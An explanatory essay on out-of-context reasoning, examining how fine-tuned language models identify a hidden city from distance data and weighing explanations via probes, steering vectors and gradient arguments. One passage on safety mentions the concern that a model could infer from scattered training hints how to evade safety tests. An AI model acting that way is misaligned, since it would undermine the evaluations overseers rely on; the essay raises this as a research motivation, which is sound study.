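# How fine-tuned language models identify a hidden entity: existing concepts, memorised facts and internal world models

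## What happens when a model is trained only on distances to a hidden city?

A large language model can sometimes draw a conclusion from information it saw only in training, even when the prompt contains neither that information nor any reasoning steps. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In the standard example, from *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues (2024) took GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, and trained it further on thousands of short questions and answers about places such as "City 50337". Every answer gave a distance or a compass direction, such as "City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago" or "City 50337 is north of Kinshasa". No document gave the city's real name. Yet when later asked which city the number stood for, the model could answer "Paris". It could also name the country and pick out a French dish from a list.

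Paris is the hidden entity in this example, the real thing that the training data describes only indirectly. "City 50337" is its code name, an uninformative label that stands for it. A single document, such as one giving a distance of 11,800 km from Santiago, only places the city somewhere on a circle of that radius around Santiago. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which meets the first in at most two points, and a third distance usually settles which point is right. A person could find the city by drawing these circles on a globe, but the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any working.

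### Inside a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text. During this phase, called pretraining, the model learns facts such as that Paris is in France. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific dataset. The model predicts an answer, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

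Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA uses fewer computing resources by freezing the weights and training a small low-rank adapter. A layer of the original model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W. LoRA also makes it easier to study what fine-tuning did, because BA is the only change to the layer and can alter its output in only eight independent directions.

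A model consists of a stack of such layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. A representation of something is a pattern in the activations that carries information about it and that later layers can use. Researchers can change what the model does without changing the prompt by adding a fixed vector v, called a steering vector, to activations in the residual stream, which turns an activation h into h + v.

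To find out what an activation contains, researchers often train a linear probe, which is a linear map that predicts some quantity from the activation. A probe for latitude would have the form w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are fitted on some cities and tested on others. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) used a linear probe to predict continents. They gave a model prompts such as "Paris is located in", took the activation at the place name, compressed it to 16 numbers and fitted a linear classifier to predict the continent. They then tested the classifier only on places not used in the fitting. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

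Finding out which information steers a model's answer requires a causal intervention, which means changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) moves an activation from one prompt (the donor) into the model's run on another (the receiver). Suppose the donor prompt is a question about the language of Japan and the receiver prompt is a different kind of question about France. If the model outputs "French", the activation carried the kind of question but not the country, whereas "Japanese" means it carried the donor's finished answer. At the layer where the effect peaked, the "French" type of output occurred at rates of 0.79 to 0.86, depending on the model, and the "Japanese" type at no more than 0.11. A probe could have found traces of both kinds of information at that layer without showing which one steered the answer.

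### Inductive out-of-context reasoning

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) suggests two places where reasoning could happen if its steps don't appear in the text. The first is the forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token. For example, a model told to answer immediately when asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born may say Camilo José Cela, presumably by combining her birth year with a list of laureates during the forward pass. The second is training, when a model may work out a pattern as it finds a compact way to fit its data.

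Evans credits Berglund and colleagues with first defining out-of-context reasoning, in 2023. In their experiments, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a model was trained on text stating that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and it replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. That training data stated the fact the model needed. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, the model instead infers a hidden fact from many training documents, none of which states the fact or is enough on its own to infer it.

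Treutlein and colleagues define this formally. Let z be a latent state, the hidden information, which here is the real location behind each code name. One function, φT, turns z into training documents, and the researchers fine-tune the model on a sample d1, d2, …, dn from φT(z). A different function, φE, turns the same z into test questions Q. The questions must differ in form from the documents and require knowledge from pretraining, and the test prompt must not contain any training documents. The model must also be unable to do well on Q unless it has learned z from the documents. This last condition is hard to guarantee, and much of the experiment's design is meant to satisfy it.

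### The Locations experiment

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues asked for the distance and direction between each one and 500 known cities, and phrased each question in five ways, which gave 5,000 examples per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities, including the distance from each city to itself, raised the count to 5,045 per city and 25,225 in all. They trained GPT-3.5 on the full set once, in just under 800 updates.

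Most of the design serves to close off ways of succeeding without the inference:

- The code names were random five-digit numbers, so pretraining could not have taught the model anything about them. The researchers ran ten separate fine-tunes with fresh numbers, phrasings and comparison cities, so that one number with a lucky association could not carry the result.
- Every known city lay at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. Otherwise a single document might give the game away, since a big city 20 km from Versailles can hardly be anything but Paris.
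- The researchers added random noise of up to 200 km in either direction to each distance, converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded to the nearest hundred. A model that had memorised an exact table of distances from Paris could not simply spot a matching entry.
- They drew countries at random first and then took the largest city not yet used, because a plain draw from all cities would have favoured countries that have a great many of them.

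The noise rules out an exact match with a memorised distance, but not a rough one. A distance of 11,800 km is still close to whatever figure for Santiago and Paris the model may have seen in pretraining, and hundreds of rough matches could be enough to identify the hidden city.

Two further choices made the task easier. The system prompt, which preceded every question in training and testing, described a GPS company that assigns unique IDs to cities around the world, and an assistant with access to the database of their real names. The model therefore only had to work out which real city "City 50337" was. The researchers also deliberately picked famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 took it for Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The model seems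 to have learned something like "the famous city around here" from the distances, and the success rates below are for cities that this description is enough to identify.

### Results, and the baseline behind them

GPT-3.5 did well on the task it was trained for. For cities at least 2,000 km away that it had not seen in fine-tuning, its median error, averaged over the ten fine-tunes, was 283 km. It got the compass directions right every time. Paris and London are about 340 km apart, so one estimate with this error would barely distinguish them, though many together could. The estimates were worse for cities closer than 2,000 km. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to difficulty producing distances shorter than any in training. The failure is still surprising, because a model that can identify City 50337 as Paris might be expected to estimate roughly how far it is from Brussels.

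When asked to name the city behind a code name, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. To judge that figure, we need to know how often they would have answered "Paris" anyway, since it is a natural guess for any unnamed city. Comparing against the model before fine-tuning is too lenient a test, because that model mostly refuses to answer and so scores close to zero.

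Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a shuffled-prompt baseline. They kept the target answer fixed, for example "Paris", and averaged its probability over questions about randomly chosen code names. If the model always answers with one of the five hidden cities, the probabilities of the five answers to any question add up to 1. The five cities' baselines then also add up to 1, so they average 20% however accurate the model is. For example, a model that always answered "Paris" would score 100% on Paris and zero on the other four, which also averages 20%. If the model sometimes names a city outside these five, the average baseline falls below 20%. A general preference for famous cities can't raise the score above this baseline, so the 56% must come from a link between particular code names and particular cities.

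The multiple-choice questions had five options, and here the untrained model could serve as the baseline because it would pick a letter. When the options were France and its neighbours, even an untrained model did well, because it tends to choose the country in the middle. The researchers therefore used Belgium's neighbours, which include France but are not centred on it. The fine-tuned models still picked the right country. They also picked the right city from the capitals of nearby countries, and even from cities in the same country, such as Paris against Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. I would not read much precision into the same-country result, given how the Ankara trial went and that Paris is by far the most famous of the five cities.

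The food questions are more demanding because the model has to connect the code name to a country and the country to its cooking, such as City 50337 to France and France to boeuf bourguignon. GPT-4 listed the dishes, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country, so a wrong answer would not simply mean that the model didn't know the dish. When the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries, the models put 57% of their probability on the correct dish, compared with 20% for random guessing.

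Over five fine-tunes, GPT-4 had a lower error than GPT-3.5 on far cities (about 180 km), handled near cities better, and answered the questions about names, countries and food more reliably. Larger models may be better at such inference, but the Locations task can't establish this because GPT-4 also learned the distances more accurately. Three of the paper's other tasks give stronger evidence, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on their indirect questions without doing any better on the training task. Treutlein and colleagues still draw no conclusion about scale, because OpenAI ran the fine-tuning behind a paid service and the two models may have differed in architecture and training method as well as size.

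A handful of distances is enough to find a city, so it is unclear how much evidence the model gathered across its training documents. The paper's Coins task helps answer this. Each training document reported a single flip of a named coin, and the model had to determine whether the coin was biased with probability 0.7 or 0.8. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 0.8 coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 0.7 coin, consistently enough for the researchers to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 fine-tunes correctly. That difference must have drawn on information from over a hundred documents.

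### The same data in the prompt

Researchers can also give a model information in its prompt, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Treutlein and colleagues put 10, 100 or 200 of the training documents before each question. They used documents with the largest comparison cities they had, nearly always about the place in question. They did not let GPT-3.5 write out any reasoning, and they reported the best of the three results, which was no better than the baseline. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did better when asked for distances and for names, but still fell short of fine-tuning.

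They take this as a sign that the inference happens during training, and the argument is a good one. If fine-tuning had only stored the distances, the model would have to recall several of them and solve for the city's location in one forward pass when asked. GPT-3.5 fails even when the distances are in the prompt and it only has to solve for the location. So it very likely doesn't manage both steps together, and something about the city's identity must already be in place before the question is asked.

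It is less clear how much of the answer must already be in place after training. Training might attach the code name to Paris itself, or only to a rough position in north-western Europe, which the model then uses during the forward pass to pick the most famous city in the area. Both are compatible with the model's failure when the documents are in the prompt. The argument also assumes that solving the problem from text in the prompt is no harder than solving it from memory, and nobody has shown this for GPT-3.5. I am less worried about the difference between 200 documents in the prompt and 5,045 in training, because a few distances are enough in principle and going from 10 documents to 200 brought little or no improvement.

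Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information through fine-tuning and in a prompt, and found that, overall, in-context learning can generalise more flexibly. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out the effect of fine-tuning and made no effort to optimise the prompts, so their results do not show that models in general learn better from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also improve inference from a prompt. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that models became markedly more likely to infer the current context after fine-tuning on sequences of a task whose rules switch partway. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds the weakness its title describes, but also evidence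 that written-out reasoning may give models another way to use these representations.

A current reasoning model might well identify Paris if given 200 distances in its prompt and time to think. That would tell us little about where GPT-3.5 worked out the city, because GPT-3.5 was not allowed to reason in writing. But it would mean that researchers can't assume new models also fail when given the distances in the prompt, and would have to test each one under the same ban on written reasoning.

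### Evidence from newer models

The Locations numbers date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. Its service gave no access to their weights, so nobody outside the company could examine what the fine-tuning had changed. The effect also appears in models with public weights. Treutlein and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3 on a task where the model had to infer the values of hidden binary variables, and Wang and colleagues have since reproduced out-of-context reasoning in Google's Gemma 3.

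Mehri and Schütze ran a related but slightly different test on more models, eleven open-weight ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation the models had already learned, such as place to continent, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, such as crab for Europe and zebra for Asia. They fine-tuned each model on some of the places, in sentences about emblems in an imaginary novel, without ever mentioning continents. They then asked for the animals of places they had left out. If a model trained on "crab" for Paris also outputs "crab" for Munich, it has generalised from something the two cities share.

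Across 70 such relations, success varied widely and correlated with how easily a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was 0.87 to 0.92, and it was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recite the original facts, how many answers and training examples there were, and how often the subjects occur in pretraining text. The experiment differs from Locations in that Munich appears under its own name and nobody asked the models what the animals stood for. But it does suggest that models generalise from new training through relations they already represent, and that being able to recite a fact doesn't guarantee that a model can build on it.

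In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues isolate the code name more strictly by training only the embeddings of new tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens at the model's input. They teach the model relations between new symbols, for instance that a is less than b and b is less than c, then test it on combinations absent from training, such as a and c. Because all other weights stay fixed, any reasoning the model does with the new symbols must rely on mechanisms it learned in pretraining.

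In the Locations experiment, fine-tuning scored GPT-3.5 only on its answers, which were all distances or directions. A model that gave every answer perfectly but couldn't name City 50337 would have had the same loss as one that could. No training example paired that code name with "Paris" or mentioned food. The fine-tuned model still correctly identified the city's name, country and cuisine a little over half the time.

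## What are the competing explanations, and what does each predict?

An explanation of the Locations result has to answer two questions: what fine-tuning linked "City 50337" to, and where the model gets the number when it gives a distance from City 50337 to Lima. The answers are largely independent. A model could firmly link the code name to Paris while having no internal map of the world, only distances memorised from its pretraining text, or it could have an excellent map without ever learning where the code name belongs on it.

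### What does fine-tuning link the code name to?

Fine-tuning might only build a circuit that stores the distance from City 50337 to each of the 500 comparison cities, such as about 11,800 km for Santiago. GPT-3.5 saw each of these distances in five phrasings, so it had some chance to memorise them. Good scores on training-like questions don't rule out memorisation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) fine-tuned 278 small models on a geometric task about cities. The models that never generalised to new combinations of cities did as well on training-like questions as the models that generalised.

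According to the existing-concept explanation, the model already had a representation of Paris, and fine-tuning taught it to activate this representation when it reads the code name. Everything else the model knows about Paris, including its distances from other places, its country and its food, comes from earlier training.

Fine-tuning might instead give the code name a new point on an internal map. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) defines a model M as having learned a representation of a world if some probe P can recover the hidden attributes z of every entity e from the model's activations, so that P(M(e)) ≈ z. Here z is a city's latitude and longitude, so City 50337 would be on the map if the probe that works for known cities also recovered the right coordinates from its activation. The model could then represent the city's position without treating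 it as Paris. It might still answer "Paris" when asked for a name, because Paris is the best-known city at that spot.

These last two possibilities differ in what else the model would know about the hidden city. With a link to Paris, it could use what it already knows about Paris, such as the Louvre and the Seine, whereas with a link to a position, it would have only what it can work out from that position, such as the country and the likely climate.

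### Where does the distance come from?

If the model has linked the hidden entity to Paris, it might recall the distance to Lima because its pretraining text contained it. The number of distances to store grows quickly with the number of cities. Five thousand cities form about 12.5 million pairs, while their latitudes and longitudes come to only 10,000 numbers. But most of those pairs probably never appear together in any text, so training a model to predict text would do little to make it store all the distances.

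A simpler possibility is that the model uses rough rules, such as one typical distance for each pair of continents, adjusted for direction. Paris is about 7,300 km from Recife and 11,600 km from Santiago, so any single figure for South America would be wrong by more than 2,000 km for at least one of them. GPT-3.5's average error was 283 km, which requires a more precise method.

One finer rule is to reuse the distance stored for a nearby city. The distances from Paris to two cities can't differ by more than the distance between those cities, so a model that has stored the distance from Paris to Lima can reuse it for a town 150 km from Lima and be wrong by at most 150 km. With 500 comparison cities spread over the world, this rule might give good estimates for many other places. But the model must represent which places are close together, which is already a small part of a map.

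The remaining option is computation from coordinates. For two places with latitudes φ1 and φ2 and longitudes λ1 and λ2, the distance d over the Earth's surface satisfies

cos(d/R) = sin φ1 sin φ2 + cos φ1 cos φ2 cos(λ1 − λ2),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. A model need not follow this formula. Any procedure that takes two positions and returns roughly the right distance, for pairs it has never met, would count as computing from a world model.

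Answers to the two questions can combine in several ways. Fine-tuning could link the code name to the existing concept of Paris, after which a circuit retrieves the memorised distance from Paris to Lima. This accounts for the correct names, countries and dishes, and for many of the distances, without requiring the model to have a map. The model could also use the link to Paris to compute the distance from coordinates. If fine-tuning instead creates a new point on a map, the model can't recall distances from that point, because no pretraining text gives them. It would have to compute them or use those of known places nearby.

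### The proposals so far

Most proposals concern how the model links a name to its hidden value. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that a name such as "City 50337" may help the model by giving it somewhere to store the value and by indicating what kind of thing it has to learn. In an online summary of the work, the researchers speculated that fine-tuning might write the value into the name's input embedding.

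They also saw that this explanation was incomplete. A tokeniser can split the same name into different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it. Those tokens have separate embeddings, so a value written into one would be missing from the other, yet the fine-tuned models could use the names either way. The models could also answer reversed questions, where they were given a value and had to produce the matching name. A changed input embedding doesn't explain this, because the name is in the output rather than the input. The researchers still thought the models probably learn some internal representation of the name that carries the value.

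Earlier work found that models trained on a relationship in one order often fail when asked for it in the other, a weakness known as the reversal curse. But in the Functions task, models that learned simple arithmetic functions under random six-letter names could work back from an output to the input. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models avoided the reversal curse by applying what they already knew about inverting functions, which a list of stored input–output pairs would not have given them.

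The Mixture of Functions task tests whether a name is necessary. Each fine-tune used two of five functions, such as x − 1 and 3x. Each training document showed three input–output pairs from one of the two, with only an instruction to map the input to the output. Afterwards, the models were poor at picking out the right pair of functions, but better than the baseline, and they could also tell how many functions there were. So a name is not strictly necessary, although the models may have tied what they learned to the format of the prompt.

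Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of that summary that the name was never important. In his example, early layers register text of the form f(…), somewhat later layers enter a state that amounts to "the function x − 176", and the rest of the network draws inferences from that state and produces an answer. On his account, before fine-tuning, the model lacks only the connection from f(…) to the idea of x − 176. At first f(…) activates all such ideas by tiny, random amounts, and thousands of small updates then strengthen the right connection. In the Mixture of Functions task, any number from the user, or even any input at all, could come to activate the right idea.

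Thane Ruthenis, another participant, interpreted the result similarly and found a single learned concept unexciting, but worried that learned concepts might build on one another. Training could use one implicit pattern as a component of the next, and might eventually produce patterns that nobody has written down, can assess for safety or knows how to elicit. Ruthenis also thought it notable that a model trained only to predict a function's outputs could write down the function's definition, an ability that seemed to have appeared by coincidence. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that pretraining had already taught the model to turn the idea of x − 176 into the text "x − 176", because doing so helps to predict code and maths homework. One of the paper's authors accepted that such explanations make sense, but pointed out that the models learn the training task more reliably than they learn to describe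 what they have inferred.

There is a little evidence on whether learned concepts combine. Treutlein and colleagues asked a model for the composition of two functions it had learned separately, and it beat the baseline by 6%. For sums and differences, it beat the baseline by 20%. To help, they had also trained the model on such combinations of other functions. These results show a weak ability to use two learned functions together when asked. The tower Ruthenis described would require more, because training itself would have to use one learned concept to form another.

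A later reviewer said they would not have predicted the result, but found it less surprising in hindsight. They reasoned that the general solution is simpler than the alternatives and that gradient descent has a signal to follow towards it, at least if the model represents the concept linearly.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* states the existing-concept explanation as an explicit hypothesis, though Wang and colleagues call it fuzzy. They propose that the model already represents the hidden concept, that circuits for many other tasks use that representation, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that steers activations towards it. This goes further than Byrnes's account because it specifies how the missing connection could work: a single added vector might be enough. It does not explain how the model gets from Paris to a number of kilometres.

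### Is it reasoning?

Byrnes also doubted that "reasoning" was the right word. If an algorithm strengthens a connection thousands of times until the code name activates the right concept, no single step looks like drawing a conclusion. He said he would call this process reasoning only if a model reasons every time it outputs a token, and he was not inclined to say it does.

Evans, a co-author of the Locations paper, uses "reasoning" more broadly, to cover probabilistic and inductive inference as well as logical deduction, including inference during training. He concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or memorised its response, so they look for examples it is very unlikely to have memorised. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also classes the Locations result as inductive out-of-context reasoning.

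Much of this dispute is about what the word "reasoning" describes. Evans and *Out-of-Context Abduction* apply it to the relation between the evidence and the conclusion: the model is trained on many distances and identifies a city that none of them names. Byrnes applies it to the process that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. Fitting a straight line to a set of points is also an inductive inference by the first, broader standard, though few people would call it reasoning.

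The choice of word matters more when people draw conclusions about safety. Treutlein and colleagues had in mind a model that infers how to evade safety tests from hints scattered through its training data. Such a model would have to form hypotheses, make inferences from them and check for contradictions. If fine-tuning merely strengthened a link to Paris, the Locations result shows none of these abilities. Treutlein and colleagues think the models of 2024 are unlikely to show the ability in situations relevant to safety, which would need much more complex reasoning.

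### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Predictions about the link | Predictions about the distance | Does it separate the explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant comparison cities absent from fine-tuning | Stored answers: failure, except close to a trained city. Existing concept or new point: success | Recall: success if pretraining text gave the distance. Rough rules: errors that grow with the size of the regions. Computation: small errors throughout | Partly. Success counts against stored answers only if the test cities lie far from all trained ones |
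| Nearby cities | Stored answers: failure. Existing concept or new point: success | Recall or computation: success. Rough rules: errors that are large for the distance | No. Training on long distances may spoil short answers under every explanation |
| Country and food | Stored answers: chance level. Existing concept: success. New point: success on the country, and through it on the food | None | Separates stored answers from both alternatives, but not an existing concept from a new point |
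| Hidden place in mid-ocean | Stored answers: success on trained pairs only. Existing concept: confusion with a known place. New point: consistent distances to all cities | Recall: failure. Rough rules: rough answers. Computation: success | Yes, for both questions, if the model succeeds |
| Obscure city pairs | None | Recall: much larger errors than for pairs that texts often mention. Rough rules: similar errors for both. Computation: errors that depend on how well the model places each city | Yes for the distance, no for the link |
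| Similarity of the learned vectors across training runs | Stored answers: low. Existing concept: high, if one vector stands for it. New point: high in the directions that carry position | None | Partly. High similarity would count against stored answers, but low similarity settles little |

GPT-3.5's trouble with nearby cities doesn't favour either a map or recall, because both explanations predict success. Even without a map, the model should be able to recall that Brussels is about 260 km from Paris, since its training data very likely included that figure. Under either explanation, the failure could be due to the lack of short distances in fine-tuning. A better test would ask whether City 50337 is closer to Brussels or to Madrid, which requires a position but no short distance in the answer.

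A model may not represent where an obscure city is, so large errors on obscure pairs would not be evidence that it recalls distances rather than computing them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cities that are each well known but seldom appear together, such as Winnipeg and Kampala. A model that computes distances should do nearly as well on that pair as on Paris and New York, while a model that recalls them should do much worse.

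Researchers could separate a concept from a position by replacing the country and food questions with questions about facts that don't follow from geography, such as which Olympic Games the city has hosted. But a model with only a position could still infer that the city is Paris and answer from that. To tell these two routes apart, researchers would need to look at the order in which the information appears inside the model.

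Wang and colleagues found low similarity between the vectors learned in different training runs. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. This seems a more direct test, but later layers may respond to only some directions in the residual stream. Two vectors that agree in those directions and differ widely elsewhere could then steer the model in the same way despite their low cosine similarity. The finding therefore counts against the simplest version of the existing-concept explanation, in which every run finds the same vector, but other versions remain possible.

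The mid-ocean test best separates the explanations. Suppose the hidden place is open water 700 km north of the Azores. If fine-tuning can only link a code name to a known place, the model may link it to the Azores. Its distances would then be several hundred kilometres too short for Dakar, to the south, and too long for Reykjavik, to the north, unless fine-tuning also stored corrections. If the model instead added a new point to an internal map, its distances would not show this pattern. Failure would be harder to interpret. Park expects a model with well-organised representations to take in new cities seamlessly, but notes that if it doesn't, either the representations are fractured or gradient descent can't make the right update to them. When Park trained small models on new cities using distances alone, the models could use those cities only for distances.

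Success on the mid-ocean test would not refute every version of the existing-concept explanation either. Byrnes stressed that a model can represent things absent from its training data, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate. Treutlein and colleagues found that models could also learn functions such as x + 883, which are probably rare in pretraining text. If "a spot in the Atlantic at 45° north, 28° west" counts as a concept the model already has, then linking a code name to that concept is much the same as giving the name a new point on the map. The test can rule out only the narrower claim that fine-tuning must attach the name to a particular place the model already knows.

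## Why would gradient descent settle on a concept the model already has?

Gradient descent is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. For each batch of training examples, it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the trainable numbers would raise the loss fastest, and moves the numbers slightly in the opposite direction. Each step is computed only to make a few distances less wrong, not to find Paris. The existing-concept explanation therefore has to account for why hundreds of such steps should lead to a representation of Paris. The proposed reason is that a step towards Paris improves nearly all the distances at once, while most other steps improve some and worsen others.

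### How the gradients add up

The argument is simplest when training can change only one vector. Freeze the model's own weights, and let v be a vector added to the activation at the code name "City 50337". The rest of the model turns v into a predicted distance F_c(v) to each comparison city c. Suppose a training document gives that distance as y_c. The real loss scores the tokens of the answer, but squared error is a reasonable stand-in:

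L_c(v) = ½(F_c(v) − y_c)², so ∇L_c(v) = (F_c(v) − y_c) ∇F_c(v).

The first factor in the gradient is the prediction error, and the second is how the prediction responds to changes in v. Training moves v against the gradient, so each document pushes v in the direction that reduces the prediction error on that document.

If a direction has no effect on later layers, moving v along it changes no prediction, so no document contributes a gradient in that direction. Other directions affect the predictions but improve them for only some cities. A direction that increases every predicted distance improves the predictions that are too short and worsens those that are too long, so the gradients along it largely cancel. A direction that changes only the predicted distance to Santiago gets a gradient only from the Santiago documents, which are about a 500th of the total.

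Moving v in a direction that makes the frozen model answer more as it would for Paris lengthens the predicted distances that are too short and shortens those that are too long. Nearly every document therefore pushes v the same way. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on about 2,500 distances for each hidden city (500 comparison cities in five phrasings). If 2,500 equal pushes agree, their sum is 2,500 times a single push. If their signs are random, the sum is typically only about 50 times a single push, because it grows with the square root of the number of pushes.

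This argument assumes that some direction v makes the frozen model treat the code name as Paris. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* gives some support for this. Wang and colleagues subtracted the activation at a code name from the activation at the real name, and found that adding the difference in early layers worked well on the test questions.

The gradient argument also assumes that the layers that produce distances already use this direction. It implies that gradient descent would settle on whatever existing representation the distance answers depend on, but it doesn't establish whether that representation is the concept of Paris or a point in northern France.

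Finally, training must not start too far from the existing concept, because a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny step. If the model computes distances from a position, moving that position partway to Paris should improve most answers a little, so the gradient should be useful even from far away. If the model looks up memorised distances under a city's name, a small step may only make the stored Paris answers slightly more probable. In Byrnes's account, the code name at first activates every concept by a tiny amount, so there would still be a gradient to follow in this case, though possibly a very small one.

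### Paris against London

London is a good test of the argument because it is only about 340 km from Paris and just as famous. The table gives distances over the Earth's surface, rounded to 10 km. The last column uses the idealised model explained below.

| Comparison city | From Paris | From London | Gap | Evidence for Paris per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 16,960 km | 16,990 km | 30 km | 0.005 nats |
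| Lima | 10,250 km | 10,170 km | 80 km | 0.036 nats |
| Tokyo | 9,710 km | 9,560 km | 150 km | 0.125 nats |

Suppose v currently makes the model answer as if City 50337 were London, and let t be the fraction of the way from London to Paris. The prediction for Sydney is 30 km too long (the error), and moving all the way to Paris would shorten it by 30 km (the response). The derivative of the loss with respect to t is the error times the response, or 30 × (−30) = −900. For Lima it is (−80) × 80 = −6,400, and for Tokyo (−150) × 150 = −22,500. The error and the response are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the derivative is negative whether Paris is nearer than London, as it is to Sydney, or farther, as it is from Lima and Tokyo. Gradient descent on each of the three documents therefore moves v towards Paris.

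By contrast, consider a direction that lengthens every prediction by 1 km per unit. Its derivatives equal the errors: +30 for Sydney, −80 for Lima, −150 for Tokyo and +330 for Kinshasa, which is about 330 km farther from London than from Paris. They sum to +130, much less than Kinshasa's alone, and with more cities they would cancel further.

In an idealised statistical model, each observed distance is the true distance plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. If the hidden city is Paris, each observation favours Paris over London by gap²/(2σ²) nats on average, where the gap is the difference between the distances predicted for Paris and for London. One nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The squared gaps for the three cities average about (100 km)², so with σ = 300 km each observation adds about 10,000/180,000, or 0.056 nats, which barely changes the odds. After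 1,000 observations the total is about 56 nats, or odds of roughly 10²⁴ to one in favour of Paris.

Both inputs are cautious. Treutlein and colleagues added noise of up to 200 km, which has a standard deviation of only about 115 km, so 300 km leaves room for the model's own imprecision. The three cities also lie in directions that make it hard to distinguish Paris from London. A distant city's distances to Paris and London differ by about 340 km × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the route to that city and the line through Paris and London. If the comparison cities lay evenly in all directions, the average evidence per distance would rise to about 0.32 nats. One distance from Kinshasa favours Paris by about 0.6 nats, which is more than a hundred distances from Sydney provide together.

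A single training example is unreliable. With a 100 km gap and σ = 300 km, the error in one document outweighs the gap and pushes v away from Paris 37% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues trained in batches of 32 documents, of which only about three gave a distance for any one hidden city, so many updates must have gone the wrong way. Over 1,000 documents, though, the expected total push towards Paris is more than ten times its standard deviation.

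### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

The 56 nats measure how much lower the total loss over 1,000 documents would be if the model answered for Paris instead of London. A Bayesian reasoner would assign probabilities to Paris, London and every other candidate, and revise them after each document. Gradient descent adjusts a single v and never compares the candidates. Where it ends up depends on the starting point, the step size and when training stops.

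In the Ankara trial, GPT-3.5 took the hidden city for Istanbul, which is far from what a Bayesian would conclude from the same data. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, almost the same as Paris and London. With 2,500 distances and the cautious figure of 0.056 nats per distance, the data would favour Ankara by about 140 nats. To answer "Istanbul", a Bayesian would need prior odds of about 10⁶⁰ to one in its favour, far more than the two cities' relative fame could reasonably justify.

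Training may have stopped at the representation of Istanbul because it was easier to reach, or it may have found roughly the right position, and the model then named the best-known city nearby. The Gaussian model may also overestimate the evidence, because it treats the errors as independent. If GPT-3.5 puts Ankara in slightly the wrong place, it makes related mistakes in every document about Ankara, and more documents won't average them out. The 56 nats for Paris may be an overestimate for the same reason, although GPT-3.5 probably places Paris more accurately.

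### The wider theory of coherent gradients

Before this experiment, *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed that agreement between gradients leads to general solutions. The proposal was meant to explain why neural networks generalise on real data even though they can also memorise random data. Similar examples have similar gradients, so the overall gradient is strongest in the directions where the gradients of many examples agree, and training changes the network most in ways that help many of them.

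Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one that it shares with the others, and either is enough to predict the target. In the average gradient, the shared feature is four times as strong as any example's own feature. If the weights start at zero, they keep this ratio, and training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the other four. A fifth example, held out of training, has the shared feature and a target of −1, and the model predicts −0.8.

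Memorising the examples, with a weight of 1 on each example's own feature and 0 on the shared one, would fit the training data equally well but predict 0 for the fifth example. The squared weights of that solution sum to 4, compared with 0.8 for the solution that gradient descent finds. With n training examples, each example's own feature contributes 1/(n + 1) of its answer, which is a fifth when n is 4. For 500 comparison cities, it would be about 0.2% if each city's own feature were as strong as the shared one.

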